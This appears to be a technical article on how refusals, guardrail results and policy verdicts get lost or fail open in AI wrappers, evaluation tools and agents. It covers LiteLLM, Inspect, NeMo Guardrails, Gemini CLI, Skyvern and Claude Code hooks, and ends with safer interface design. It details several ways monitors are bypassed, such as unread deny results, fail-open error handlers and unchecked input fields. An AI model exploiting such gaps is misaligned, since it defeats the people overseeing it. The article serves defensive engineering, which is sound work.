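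Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, keeps the values separate. Its *StopReason* lists `refusal` for a classifier that intervened, `contentFiltered` for other safety filters and `guardrailIntervened` for a guardrail policy. NVIDIA's NeMo Relay has one `ContentFilter` value, but NVIDIA doesn't list Anthropic's `refusal` under it, so a refusal probably becomes `Unknown`, with the original text attached.

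| Library | Main value for the refusal | Detail it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | `content_filter` | Category and explanation, in a second field |
| LiteLLM | `content_filter` | The word "refusal", in a second field |
| Strands | `refusal` | The distinction is in the main value |
| NeMo Relay | Probably `Unknown` | The original text, attached to the value |

An application that reads only the main value can recognise a refusal in the first three libraries. With NeMo Relay, it would also have to read the attached text. Only Strands separates a refusal from other filtering without a second field, but its main value doesn't contain the category of harm.

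A second field is most useful when the main value is misleading. When a Gemini model produces a tool call that software can't read, LiteLLM reports `stop`, the value for a normal ending. An agent that reads only this value would treat a failed action as a finished reply, so LiteLLM advises agent developers to check the second field, `native_finish_reason`.

Bifrost, another gateway, converts Google's finish reasons into a status. `SAFETY` becomes "incomplete", while `STOP`, `MAX_TOKENS` and "other" become "completed". If "other" covers all the remaining values, a reply that Google stopped for prohibited content gets the same status as one that ended normally.

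### Wrappers that lost the refusal

Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents on Claude, once left refusals out of its final results. The only straightforward way to detect one was to turn on partial streaming, which delivers the reply in pieces, and search the raw events for the stop reason. Anthropic fixed this by adding the stop reason to every result message, including those that report errors.

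The sample code for the new field shows how easily a developer can lose the distinction again. The function `safe_query` returns the model's answer, or `None` if no result message arrives. If it finds a refusal, it prints a notice and also returns `None`. Code that calls `safe_query` therefore can't tell a refusal from a missing result, although the SDK distinguishes them.

LiteLLM took much longer than some other projects to recognise the new stop reason, `refusal`. The code editor Zed (2025) added support for it on 23 May 2025. LiteLLM's equivalent change appears in *v1.83.3-stable*, the notes for an April 2026 release. *Verify Docker Image Signature*, another set of LiteLLM release notes, describes the change as a fix that maps `refusal` to `content_filter`. LiteLLM doesn't record what applications received before the change.

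That fix didn't cover every route through the gateway. LiteLLM can also return replies in the format of OpenAI's newer Responses interface, which has a status instead of a finish reason. CodSpeed's *fix(responses): map refusal stop_reason to incomplete status in streaming* separately repaired streamed replies in this format. A wrapper with several output formats needs a correct mapping for each one, both with and without streaming.

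Even a catch-all value can hide a failure. In Vercel's AI SDK, a popular JavaScript library, the code that handles OpenAI's replies initially set the finish reason to "other" and replaced it when the real one arrived. If the connection closed early, the value stayed "other". According to a fix published on GitHub, one application checked for a missing finish reason but not for this default, so it saved a partial reply as a normal message and didn't tell the user. With the fix, the application also reads the provider's original value and treats the reply as cut off if the main value is "other" and the original is undefined.

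Adding detail later can also break existing software. In *Backward compatibility and breaking changes*, ex0ns reported that all earlier versions of the developer's package stopped working after the AI SDK was upgraded on a server, because of a newly added finish reason field. This is one user's account, but it helps explain why wrapper maintainers may hesitate to expose more detail once applications depend on the simpler format.

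### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

In Inspect, a refusal can change the result of a safety test. By default, Inspect scores a refusal like any other reply, usually as zero. UK AISI warns that this score looks the same as a genuine failure at the task.

Suppose a model is given 200 cybersecurity tasks, refuses 50 and solves 90 of the other 150. Its score is 45%, although it solved 60% of the tasks it attempted. The score therefore understates how dangerous the model could be without its classifier. If a fallback model then solves 20 of the refused tasks, the score rises to 55%, which combines the two models' results and isn't accurate for either one. Because Inspect records which model answered, an analyst can separate their results.

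Evaluators can instead set `fail_on_refusal`, which turns each refusal into an error with the category attached. With Inspect's other default settings, the first such error stops the whole test, so they usually need to change a second setting. Some agent software running inside Inspect catches every error from its model calls, which hides the refusal again.

Inspect's developers have had to keep revising how it recognises refusals. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists these repairs, among others:

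| Release | What changed |
|---|---|
| 21 August | Inspect stopped storing filtered replies for reuse, so a retry no longer returned the same stored refusal |
| 30 August | Content-policy blocks in the middle of OpenAI's streamed replies became `content_filter` instead of failing the task |
| 25 September | The same change for refusals by xAI's Grok models that report "I can't help with that request" |
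| 1 October | The same change for OpenAI's blocks on biological risk |
| 15 October | Grok models and Meta's Muse models began to report refusals when Inspect reached them through LiteLLM |

Before these repairs, Inspect could record a refusal as a wrong answer for one company's model and as a technical error for another's. A comparison between the two models would then have depended partly on the wrapper.

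Inspect can also lag behind a provider. UK AISI writes in Inspect's documentation that Anthropic's programming interface doesn't report the category of a refusal when a fallback model answers. Anthropic's `fallback` block now includes the category, so an application that reads Anthropic's reply directly can get it. Anthropic's charges for early refusals depend on this category. Without it, Inspect leaves all of these refusals out of its cost estimates when a fallback answers, so a test with a spending limit can cost more than Inspect calculates.

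### How a match became permission

A framework can also lose the result of its own check. In Liao's NeMo Guardrails case, described earlier, the framework ignored a match from a pattern detector. NVIDIA suggests using this detector for credit card and Social Security numbers, among other things. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*, it returns a record with three fields:

```
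is_match      true
text          (the text it checked)
detections    (the patterns that matched)
```

NeMo Guardrails has to turn this record into a decision to block or allow. Each check can supply its own function for this, called an output mapping. If a check doesn't have one, the framework uses the default in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, which works like this:

```python
def should_block(result):
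    if isinstance(result, bool):
        return not result        # True is taken to mean "allowed"
    if isinstance(result, (int, float)):
        return result < 0.5      # a low number means "block"
    return False                 # allow everything else
```

The detector's record is neither a boolean nor a number, so the last line allows the output whatever the record contains. Liao reports only that the detector had no output mapping, but this default is probably why the framework let the text through. The repaired version adds a mapping that blocks the output when `is_match` is true.

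If the detector had returned only the boolean `is_match`, the framework would have blocked harmless text and allowed every match, because the default mapping treats `True` as allowed and the detector uses it to mean that it found something forbidden. Decisions would also be reversed for a check that returns a probability of harm, because the default blocks low numbers. A developer would probably notice these reversals quickly, since harmless text would stop getting through. With the record, harmless text passed as it should, so only a forbidden pattern could expose the mistake.

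Inspect had a related fault in its system for approving an agent's tool calls. An approver, either a person or a program, can answer "modify" and supply a changed version of the call. If an approver answered "modify" without supplying a changed version, Inspect ran the original call. Since 9 October 2026, it has rejected the call instead.

### Four ways to lose the evidence

Liao sorted the 18 confirmed failures into four families, according to where the path from evidence to decision first broke.

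| Family | What the monitor or framework got wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Which object holds the evidence | 5 |
| Adapter | How a result turns into an action | 5 |
| Authority | Which of two conflicting sources to trust | 4 |
| Surface | Which kinds of input the monitor must inspect | 4 |

Liao's example of a carrier failure comes from Invariant, a tool that checks agents' actions against policies. Its analyser correctly matched a forbidden tool call nested inside a message. But the software had labelled only the outer message "pending", not the call itself. Because the analyser was checking for violations among pending actions, it discarded the match.

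NeMo's missing output mapping is an adapter failure, since the detector worked and the connection to the blocking decision did not.

An authority failure can occur only when there are two descriptions of the same event. For example, an agent's message might contain harmless text alongside structured data that calls a forbidden tool. If the monitor checks the text while the framework acts on the structured data, the monitor approves the text but the forbidden call runs. Inspect had a fault of this kind until a release on 31 October 2026. An agent could declare a tool under a different name, and Inspect's approval policies didn't always receive the name of the tool that would run.

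Surface failures occur when a framework accepts a new kind of input before anyone extends the monitor to cover it. A guardrail might read the user's text from a field called `messages`, while a newer request format puts the text in `input`. The model receives the full request and answers normally, but the guardrail checks an empty field. Images and streamed replies can similarly bypass a text monitor.

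Fourteen of the 18 failures affected enforcement. In five, the older software let through content that the repaired version blocked or rewrote. In three, an agent continued past a point where it should have stopped or asked a person. In the other six, a safety rule, a limit on tool use or a policy update didn't take effect. One of the 14 relied on an artificial component to show the consequence. Of the remaining four, three removed evidence from a verifier or a safety prompt, and one hid it from a monitoring channel.

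LiteLLM accounts for four of the 18 cases and Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, for three. NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel have two each, and seven other projects have one each. Six of the cases are in software not written in Python.

### Canary contracts

To confirm a failure, Liao used a test called a canary contract. The canary is a harmless marker that the monitor should recognise, such as the name of a forbidden tool or an invented password. The tester places it only on the path that a repair changed, then runs the software from just before the repair and the repaired version. For each version, the test asks whether the monitor saw the marker and whether the right decision followed. In the NeMo case, the results were:

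| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did the detector find the marker? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the framework block the output? | No | Yes |

A test of the detector alone would have passed both times. The second question exposes the fault. For the guardrail that reads the wrong field, the answer to the first question would already be "no", so a developer would know to repair the monitor's input instead of its connection to the decision.

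The marker's location matters more than what it contains. If a tester puts the same forbidden text in both `messages` and `input`, a guardrail that reads only `messages` will block the request, and the test will pass even though the guardrail never looked at `input`. A cleverly worded attack wouldn't help, because the test checks whether the text reaches the detector, not how well the detector recognises it. To test for an authority failure, the tester makes the two sources disagree and checks which one the monitor follows.

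Liao compared full canary contracts with partial checks in five cases, from Invariant, NeMo Guardrails, CrewAI, Haystack and LangChain. Ordinary functional checks passed in all five because they test whether a request gets a reply or a tool runs, and both happened normally in the faulty versions. A safety check that does nothing can even make these tests more likely to pass, since it never blocks a request. Checking whether the marker reached the monitor wasn't enough for NeMo or for Haystack, where an agent could continue past its intended stopping point.

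The method requires someone to state in advance what the monitor is supposed to do. Liao looked for evidence of this in existing tests, developer discussions, documentation and the behaviour of equivalent features. Without that evidence, a tester can't tell a broken safety check from a feature that nobody promised.

### What the 18 cases leave open

Liao started from repairs that developers had already made, so the collection contains no undiscovered failures. Liao also excluded crashes and older versions that failed closed. Partly because of these exclusions, all 18 failures are silent and lean towards permitting too much. They can't show whether wrappers lose blocks more often than approvals.

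For each case, Liao reproduced a faulty version and a repaired one, but never an earlier version in which the check had worked, so the cases also don't prove that software updates broke working checks. Eight of the 18 cases involved new kinds of input that the safety policy didn't yet cover. Nine involved checks that should already have worked, and Liao put the last one in neither group.

A random batch of 55 merged pull requests (code changes that maintainers have accepted) contained no confirmed case, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, the 95% confidence limit. Liao then set the rules for a further search before applying them to 300 recent closed pull requests. Search terms found 27 candidates, of which 23 failed the test for inclusion, three still awaited reproduction and one was a new confirmed failure. Even a precise rate from such a search would measure how often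 code changes repair these failures. The number of applications that still contain one could be much higher or lower.

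## What happens when an agent's safety check breaks, or nobody reads its answer?

An agent's own code can lose a safety result even when every wrapper passes it on correctly. Sometimes the check breaks and the program treats the failure as permission. In other cases the check returns "deny", but the code that carries out the action never reads it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examines these and other faults in 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and the web-browsing agent Skyvern.

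### What each model call needs

The researchers examined 496 call sites, the places where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. Many of these calls do work that ordinary code used to do, such as choosing the next tool or judging whether an action complies with a policy. The researchers found that 48% of the results the models returned could determine which operation ran next or could run as code. The program or another model used 73% of those without showing them to a person.

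A model's reply can vary from one run to the next, and text that the model reads can influence it, so the program around the call has to enforce whatever it relies on. Weng and colleagues call these conditions a contract. If a model judges the deletion in our running example, its contract might include the following:

| Stage | Condition |
|---|---|
| Before the call | The request contains the command and the policy that applies to it |
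| In the prompt | The model must answer allow, deny or ask |
| After the reply | The program accepts only those three answers and treats anything else as no decision |

Anyone reading the code can list the checks it contains, but a missing check leaves no trace. The researchers therefore used four AI agents to work out what each call site needed separately from what it had:

1. One agent read the code and described what the call had to achieve, without mentioning how the code did it.
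2. Another saw only that description and listed the conditions it implied. For each condition, it had to give a concrete failure that would occur without it.
3. A third saw only the code and listed the conditions that the code enforced.
4. The last one compared the two lists.

Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, some of it in full and some by sample, and made 17,428 judgments.

Most call sites (82%) had checks in code both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met their whole contract. Of the 2,699 conditions they needed, 63% were not fully in place. Usually the program checked the right property, but only for some values or on some paths. The largest shortfall was in checks after the reply, where 72% of conditions were unmet. Programs tended to check a reply's form but not its meaning. For example, TradingAgents, a financial agent, asks a model for at most eight market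 indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

The 5.3% figure sounds worse than it is because a call site fails if it misses a single condition. The median responsibility had four conditions, and if each had an independent 37% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 2% of the time ($0.37^4 \approx 0.019$). Even at 80% each, all four would be met only 41% of the time. The 63% figure better measures how much was missing.

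Both figures also depend on which conditions count as necessary, and other analysts might have chosen somewhat different ones. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced both lists, so both could have the same gaps. The reviewers who checked the needed conditions did not see the code, which makes it less likely that the code's omissions shaped the standard.

Developers didn't protect the important calls much better than the others. They missed 61% of the conditions at call sites whose results could steer the program or run as code, compared with 66% at other call sites.

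### Three checks that allowed too much

Besides its fixed policy rules, Gemini CLI has an optional check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model can answer allow, deny or ask the user. In simplified form, the code works like this:

```python
def check_with_model(call, policy):
    try:
        reply = ask_model(call, policy)
        if not reply:
            return ALLOW           # empty reply
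        verdict = parse(reply)
        if verdict is None:
            return ALLOW           # unreadable reply
        return verdict             # allow, deny or ask
    except Exception:
        return ALLOW               # request failed
```

The real function has six return paths, and five of them allow the call. It can deny the call only if the program can parse the model's reply. If nobody has written a policy for the tool, the model judges the call against an empty policy.

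Gemini CLI has two further guards that block an action when a check raises an error. They aren't triggered here because the function catches every error first and returns an ordinary ALLOW, which later code can't distinguish from a real approval.

The fixed rules can also stop applying. Administrators can set policies that override users' own, but Google states that Gemini CLI ignores these policies if their directory fails a security check. This prevents someone who can write to an insecure directory from granting themselves extra permissions, but it also disables any genuine prohibitions stored there.

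STORM, which writes long, Wikipedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests either "Yes." or "No." with a numbered reason. The code then does roughly this:

```python
try:
    reply = ask_model(topic)
    if reply.startswith("No"):
        return rejection_message(reply)
except Exception:
    return "Sorry, the input is inappropriate."
return "Approved"
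```

The check approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case or "I can't help with that request". A model is presumably most likely to refuse when a topic is plainly harmful, so the check may fail in the cases where it matters most. The check has the same flaw as testing for `!= "deny"`, except that here the verdict is free text.

STORM fails closed when the code raises an exception, but the user sees a message that the topic is inappropriate, even though the real problem may be a lost connection. So the developer planned for a model that couldn't be reached but not for one that answered in unexpected words. Approving a topic only when the reply begins with "Yes" would have covered both cases.

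In Skyvern, the check itself worked. A policy engine evaluated each browser action, but the code that carried out the action never read the result:

```python
decision = policy.evaluate(click)
browser.click(click.target)      # runs whatever the decision was
```

The researchers tested this with content that an attacker could control. The policy engine denied the click in all five runs, but the attack still succeeded in four. The fifth failed because of a flag on a link to another domain. A policy that records violations without blocking them can be useful for trying out a new rule, as with Kubernetes's `Audit` setting. But anyone who saw the denials in Skyvern would reasonably assume they had blocked the clicks.

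### How many of the gaps mattered

The unmet conditions amounted to 1,697 gaps. Weng and colleagues traced what the program did with each result and excluded 1,407 gaps (83%) because they posed no security threat. The largest group, 716 gaps, arose before the model replied and didn't change how the program used the reply. Other checks or validators would have stopped the bad value in 303 cases, and 84 gaps were in unused code or depended on a setting that is off by default.

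That left 290 gaps on results that an attacker or a model's mistake could exploit. In 176 of them, the missing condition was unrelated to the attack. Fixing the other 114 would have stopped or limited an attack. Many of these 114 shared a cause, so the researchers grouped them into 60 mechanisms, and they triggered 38 of those.

Failing open was common but seldom led directly to an attack in this analysis. The researchers counted 146 such gaps in 30 of the 40 agents, and only one qualified for the group of 114. This is partly because the screening rules excluded failures that only made the result worse and features that are off by default, which would include Gemini CLI's optional check. A fail-open check also does no harm until something makes it fail. The low count therefore offers some reassurance about default settings, but not about a check that an organisation has turned on and relies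 on.

Running an action without checking that it was among the options offered was more dangerous. Of the 26 exploitable gaps of this kind, 23 were part of the attack path. Some gaps could cause errors even without an attacker. JARVIS, an agent that picks AI models and tools for a task, chose a tool outside its list of candidates in all five runs because the model invented identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue.

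Codewhale, a coding agent, even ran parts of a refusal as code. It treats a certain marker in a model's reply as a sign that the reply contains Python code, which it then runs without asking anyone for approval. In one test, the model refused to run an attacker's code but mentioned the marker while explaining why, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation.

The researchers wrote patches of 1 to 366 lines for all 38 triggered mechanisms. Every patch stopped the original attack, 35 also stopped a variation on it, and 23 fixed the vulnerability completely. Some of the other 15 needed a judgment about meaning that a simple rule can't make, or stronger isolation than a patch could add. Existing unit tests covered 19 of the patched mechanisms, and all of those tests still passed.

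Weng and colleagues privately reported all 38 mechanisms to the maintainers and included the patches. Their paper doesn't record which ones the maintainers have fixed, so the cases here describe the versions the researchers analysed, and current versions may differ.

The failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. For 15 of the 22 mechanisms that never triggered, the model refused to produce the harmful value or its provider's safeguards blocked it. The researchers ran these tests on only one model, deepseek-v4-flash. A developer who switches to another model could lose that protection without changing any code.

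### Exit codes in Claude Code

Claude Code's hooks show how a small convention can decide whether a check protects anything. Many hooks are ordinary scripts, and Claude Code reads the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. By Unix convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure, with 1 the usual choice. Claude Code treats 2 as an instruction to block, while any other failure lets the action proceed on most events. This hook therefore doesn't stop the deletion:

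```python
if is_recursive_delete(command):
    print("Recursive deletion is not allowed", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(1)      # 2 would block the command
```

The user sees a notice of a hook error, and the command goes ahead. A developer who tested only the script would see the right message and the conventional failure code. Reserving exit code 2 for blocking does keep a crashed hook from stopping the agent, because a Python script that crashes also exits with 1.

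A hook can instead exit with 0 and print a structured reply containing one of the four verdicts described earlier. When hooks return different verdicts, Anthropic gives priority to deny, then defer, then ask, then allow, so an "allow" from one hook can't override a stricter verdict from another. Exit code 2 also overrides an "allow" printed by the same hook.

"Defer" is less dependable than its place in that order suggests. Claude Code honours it only in non-interactive sessions, and only when the model makes a single tool call in that turn. In an interactive session, Claude Code logs a warning and ignores the hook's result. If the model makes several calls at once, the action goes through the ordinary permission rules. In either case, "defer" would not hold a deletion that a developer wanted to approve later.

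Hooks can also be web services. If a service responds to a forbidden action with HTTP status 403, the usual code for "forbidden", Claude Code treats the response as a hook error and lets the action proceed. To block the action, the service must return a success status with "deny" in the body.

By default, most hooks can run for up to 600 seconds, so a policy hook that hangs can delay a command for ten minutes and then fail to stop it.

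The `onFailure` setting, mentioned earlier, makes such failures block the action. The table shows what happens when a hook runs before a tool call:

| What the hook does | Default | With `onFailure` set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with 0 and prints a valid verdict | The verdict applies | The verdict applies |
| Exits with 0 and prints nothing | Ordinary permission rules apply | Ordinary permission rules apply |
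| Exits with 2 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Exits with 1 and prints no verdict | Doesn't block | Blocks |
| Can't start, or runs out of time | Doesn't block | Blocks |
| Prints a malformed structured reply | Doesn't block | Blocks |

The setting requires version 2.1.295 or later. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) records checks against version 2.1.246 on 26 August 2026 and version 2.1.322 on 12 November, so Anthropic must have introduced the setting between those dates. Existing hooks don't get the stricter behaviour unless someone turns the setting on.

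Some mistakes don't count as failures, so the setting can't catch them. If a hook prints only the word "deny" and exits with code 0, Claude Code treats the word as plain text and lets the command continue. A hook attached only to the Bash shell never runs on a Windows computer where Claude Code uses PowerShell. Anthropic recommends permission rules over hooks for firm prohibitions, because the filter that decides when a hook runs is only "best-effort".

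Anthropic chose the opposite default for hooks that developers write as functions in its Agent SDK. If one of these hooks times out before a tool call, Claude Code blocks the call. For the similar hooks that screen users' prompts, Anthropic explains that the function might be a policy gate that "must not fail open". A shell script can be a policy gate too, so when a check times out, the same rule can block a call if it was written as a function and allow it if it was written as a shell script.

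### Error handling before AI agents

Programmers handled errors badly long before they used language models. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen failures in five systems that store or process data across many computers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of those, the software correctly reported an error that need not have been serious, but the error-handling code made it catastrophic.

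A quarter of the catastrophic failures happened because the program ignored an error or only wrote it to a log. In one, the database HBase was splitting a large table when the file system returned an error. HBase logged "split failed" and carried on. It had already removed its record of the old section but hadn't created the new ones, so users lost data. The developers fixed this by making HBase retry.

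Another 8% happened because the program stopped too readily. Developers of the file system HDFS wanted a storage computer to shut down if it was running an incompatible version. Their handler treated every kind of error as a version mismatch, so a brief fault in the central server shut down every storage computer.

Ignoring errors and stopping too readily both caused catastrophic failures, but ignoring errors caused about three times as many. These counts don't prove that stopping is three times safer, because the sample contains no errors that developers handled correctly, and nobody knows how often programs used each approach.

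The code checked for the error in all but one of the catastrophic cases, but its response was careless or untested. Yuan and colleagues found that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic cases. An equivalent test for an agent would make the policy service fail on purpose, then check whether the deletion still runs.

In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) found similar carelessness in 100 open-source applications that combine language models with document search. They identified 546 defects, with more than three types in 77% of the applications. In 26% of the applications, the model could reply in a format the rest of the program couldn't use. For example, h2oGPT needed a structured reply, but the model sometimes used a different format or left out a required field.

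Shao and colleagues found what they called sketchy error handling in only 10% of the applications, while Weng and colleagues found fail-open gaps in three-quarters of the agents. The two studies measured different things. Shao and colleagues counted cases where they could make an application stop working. For example, when DB-GPT, which turns requests into database queries, produced a query with a syntax error, it showed the user a generic message with no explanation and didn't try again. A program that treats a failed safety check as approval keeps working, so a search for crashes would miss it.

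### When carrying on makes sense

Continuing after some errors is reasonable. Cedar skips a policy that raises an error so that one faulty rule doesn't disable everything else. Many of Claude Code's hooks do jobs unrelated to safety, such as formatting code after an edit, loading project information or sending a notification. If a broken formatting script stopped every edit, users would probably turn off all hooks, including the ones that protect them.

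Blocking can also leave an agent stuck. Claude Code runs some hooks when the agent is about to finish, and a block at that point sends it back to work. If a hook's failure to start also counted as a block, the agent might never finish, because it can't repair the hook. Anthropic therefore made `onFailure` have no effect on those hooks.

The argument for failing open is much weaker for a check that is supposed to stop a dangerous action. An attacker may be able to cause the failure, as with certificate revocation, and that can remove the advantage failing open had in the earlier example. Gemini CLI's optional check approves an action whenever it can't read the model's reply, and the model has to read the proposed action, whose contents may come from an attacker.

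The consequences also depend on whether another safeguard remains. When a Claude Code hook fails, the ordinary permission rules still apply and may prompt the user. But many users allow all Python commands or skip permission checks, and for them the broken hook may have been the only safeguard.

Failing closed also doesn't have to shut down the whole system. The HDFS handler turned off every storage computer, but an agent can refuse one deletion and continue the rest of the project. A developer can also choose whether each action fails open or closed, as long as the error reaches code that can identify the action.

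Some products make the choice visible. A Google Cloud guardrail interface has an option named `FailOpen`, which lets a conversation continue if an error occurs during the policy check. A reviewer can find that name in a configuration much more easily than a `return ALLOW` inside an error handler. However, the same interface skips the policy check for short messages by default, and a developer has to change a separate setting to include them.

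Carrying on is also safer if somebody soon learns that the check has failed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates. One component couldn't find a file it needed and ran unfiltered for five days. It logged a message about this, but nobody read it. The system had more than 4,000 unit tests, yet a person looking at the agent's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. This is one operator's account of one system, and Wu classified the failures with help from an AI model, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere.

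Wu also found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months. Setting them to fail closed would have made no difference, because an empty command finishes without an error.

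## How can a safety signal be designed to survive careless integration?

The designer of a safety check can plan for careless developers by building a misuse-resistant interface, one where the easiest way to use it is also the safe way. Clearer documentation wouldn't have prevented the mistakes in many of the programs described so far, because their developers hadn't read it, had misread it or had forgotten to undo a temporary change. Programmers worked out most of the principles behind misuse-resistant interfaces long before AI agents existed.

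### Principles from older software

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended "fail-safe defaults", an idea they credited to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a program should allow access only when it finds a permission, rather than whenever it finds no prohibition. They argued that a mistake in such a program tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions may let someone in unnoticed. Of the two `is_safe` functions, only the one that tests `== "allow"` follows this principle.

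In *APIs* (2008), the Linux programmer Rusty Russell argued that making an interface hard to misuse matters more than making it easy to use. Russell (2008) later published a scale from 10, for an interface that nobody can get wrong, down to 1, for one that users understand only after reading the right mailing list thread. The table applies five levels of this scale to safety checks.

| Score | What it takes to get it right | A safety check at this level |
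|---|---|---|
| 9 | The compiler rejects wrong code | Code without a branch for "ask" doesn't compile |
| 7 | The obvious use is probably correct | A rule called `allow` is false unless a policy makes it true |
| 5 | Wrong code fails every time it runs | The program stops if the developer supplied no handler for "ask" |
| 4 | Following convention is enough | Any exit code except 0 blocks the action |
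| 3 | The developer must read the documentation | Exit code 2 blocks the action, but 1 doesn't |

Russell had a low opinion of level 3 because people read instructions only when they are stuck, and even then they skip the warnings. He also noted that a developer who never calls a function gets no benefit from it, however well it is designed.

Green and Smith (2016), in *Developers are Not the Enemy!*, objected to library designers who assume that developers are experts and should know better. They wanted security libraries to treat ordinary developers as their main users. *Usable Crypto APIs*, a guideline from the German university H-BRS, lists their ten recommendations. These include that incorrect use should cause visible errors and that defaults should be safe and unambiguous. Where possible, ordinary functions should include the security, so that most developers never have to deal with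 it.

### Why simplicity wasn't enough

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, tested whether simpler interfaces lead to safer code. They recruited 256 Python developers through GitHub and randomly assigned each developer one of five encryption libraries, three of which were advertised as easy to use. Each developer had two or three short tasks, such as generating a key, encrypting some text or checking a certificate.

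The simplified libraries did improve security. On tasks that used a single secret key, the odds that working code was secure were 11 to 25 times as high as with PyCrypto, the most popular library. PyCrypto leaves developers to choose details such as the encryption mode, which gives them more chances to make an insecure choice.

But one of the simplified libraries, Keyczar, was so hard to use that its users got only 23 of their 91 tasks working. Eighteen of those 23 solutions were secure, the highest share for any library, but they make up only 20% of the tasks. Keyczar's users complained about missing documentation and examples. Across all the libraries, developers who pasted in existing code had about three times the odds of getting a task to work.

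Missing features also caused problems. Keyczar and PyNaCl, another simplified library, had no built-in support for checking certificates, so developers had to improvise. The third simplified library, cryptography.io, had safe recipes for common jobs and a low-level layer named "hazmat". Tasks that needed a key pair forced developers to use the low-level layer, and the library's security advantage over PyCrypto almost disappeared.

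In 78 of 396 working solutions, the developer believed insecure code was secure. The proportion could be higher in ordinary work, because the researchers asked participants to imagine users in physical danger, and only the most persistent of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part finished the tasks.

A safety check that offers only "allow" and "deny" would probably have the same problem as Keyczar. The check would be simple, but developers who need to ask a person would have to build that step themselves. A better interface would remove the dangerous choices, support the whole task, including asking a person, and come with working code to copy.

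### Step 1: return named outcomes

The deletion check can show how this works. Its original interface, `is_safe(action)`, returned a boolean. The new one returns one of four kinds of object, shown here in simplified form:

```python
class Decision:
    def __bool__(self):
        raise TypeError("Handle each outcome by name")

class Allow(Decision):     obligations: list
class Deny(Decision):      reason: str
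class Ask(Decision):       question: str
class Undecided(Decision): cause: str
```

The `__bool__` function prevents a mistake the change would otherwise introduce. Python treats most objects as true, so if a developer wrote `if policy.check(action):` out of habit, the code would delete the directory even when the answer was `Deny`. With this function, the same line raises an error the first time it runs.

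The probability of harm can stay in a separate record for logging and later analysis, under a name such as `probability_of_harm`. The developer has no reason to compare it with 0.5, because the decision point has already applied its thresholds.

### Step 2: reject code that leaves out a case

A developer could still handle `Allow` and `Deny` and forget the other values, but some languages prevent this. The Rust compiler, for example, rejects a `match` statement that doesn't cover every possible value. It can also warn a developer who ignores a result, but a warning doesn't stop the code from compiling, and Russell had already seen programmers grow tired of such warnings.

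Python has no such compiler, but the interface can require a function for each outcome:

```python
policy.decide(action,
    on_allow=run,
    on_deny=tell_agent,
    on_ask=ask_person,
    on_undecided=hold)
```

If the developer leaves out `on_ask`, Python raises an error on every call, even when the verdict is "allow", so a test with one harmless command would expose the omission. Both versions of `is_safe` passed such tests. A developer can still write `on_ask=run`, but a reviewer can see that mistake without knowing the rest of the program.

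### Step 3: give errors and unknown values their own path

Inside `decide`, anything other than a recognised verdict goes to the function for undecided cases:

```python
try:
    reply = ask_decision_point(action, timeout=5)
except Exception as error:
    return on_undecided(action, error)

match reply.verdict:
    case "allow": return on_allow(action, reply)
    case "deny":  return on_deny(action, reply)
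    case "ask":   return on_ask(action, reply)
    case other:   return on_undecided(action, other)
```

Gemini CLI's optional check also caught every error, but it returned an ordinary approval. This design passes the cause of the error to `hold`, which can then retry after a timeout or send the action to a person. `hold` also receives the action, so a developer who has decided that reading a web page is harmless can let it continue during an outage while still stopping deletions.

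The `try` block covers only the request to the decision point. If it also covered `on_allow`, an error halfway through a deletion would look like a failed check, and the program might retry an action that had already started.

### Step 4: require a permit

None of this helps if the developer never calls `decide`. Skyvern's developers did call their policy engine, but the browser clicked without waiting for its answer. To prevent both mistakes, the tool can refuse to act without a permit from the decision point:

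```python
def delete_directory(path, permit):
    permits.redeem(permit, action="delete", target=path)
    write_log(path, permit)
    remove(path)
```

The decision point issues a permit when its verdict is "allow", or after a person has approved an "ask". `redeem` raises an error if the permit is missing, expired, already used or meant for a different action. If a developer forgets the check, the code has no permit to redeem, so the directory stays where it is.

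Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of object a capability and defined it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The OAuth failures show why `redeem` has to compare the action and the path. PrintShop accepted a genuine token that the login service had issued to a quiz app. A deletion tool that checked only whether a permit was genuine would likewise accept one issued for another directory.

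A permit can also go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. In the paper's design, the controller records every fact behind an approval and cancels the permit, called an "allowance", when one of those facts changes. The component that makes the payment holds the bank credentials and must confirm the allowance immediately before paying. No new information may enter the record between that check and the payment.

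In a scripted test of 42 cases, this controller found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the approved actions in time and compensated for the other one, which had already taken effect. The comparison system was built not to recheck approvals, so the test shows that the controller works as specified but not that it beats other designs.

A permit works only if the agent has no other way to perform the action. If the agent can also run shell commands with access to the same files, it can delete the directory without calling `delete_directory`. Bhadane and colleagues exclude such bypasses from their design's guarantees. In practice, the tool has to run as a separate service with its own credentials, and a sandbox has to keep the agent away from the files.

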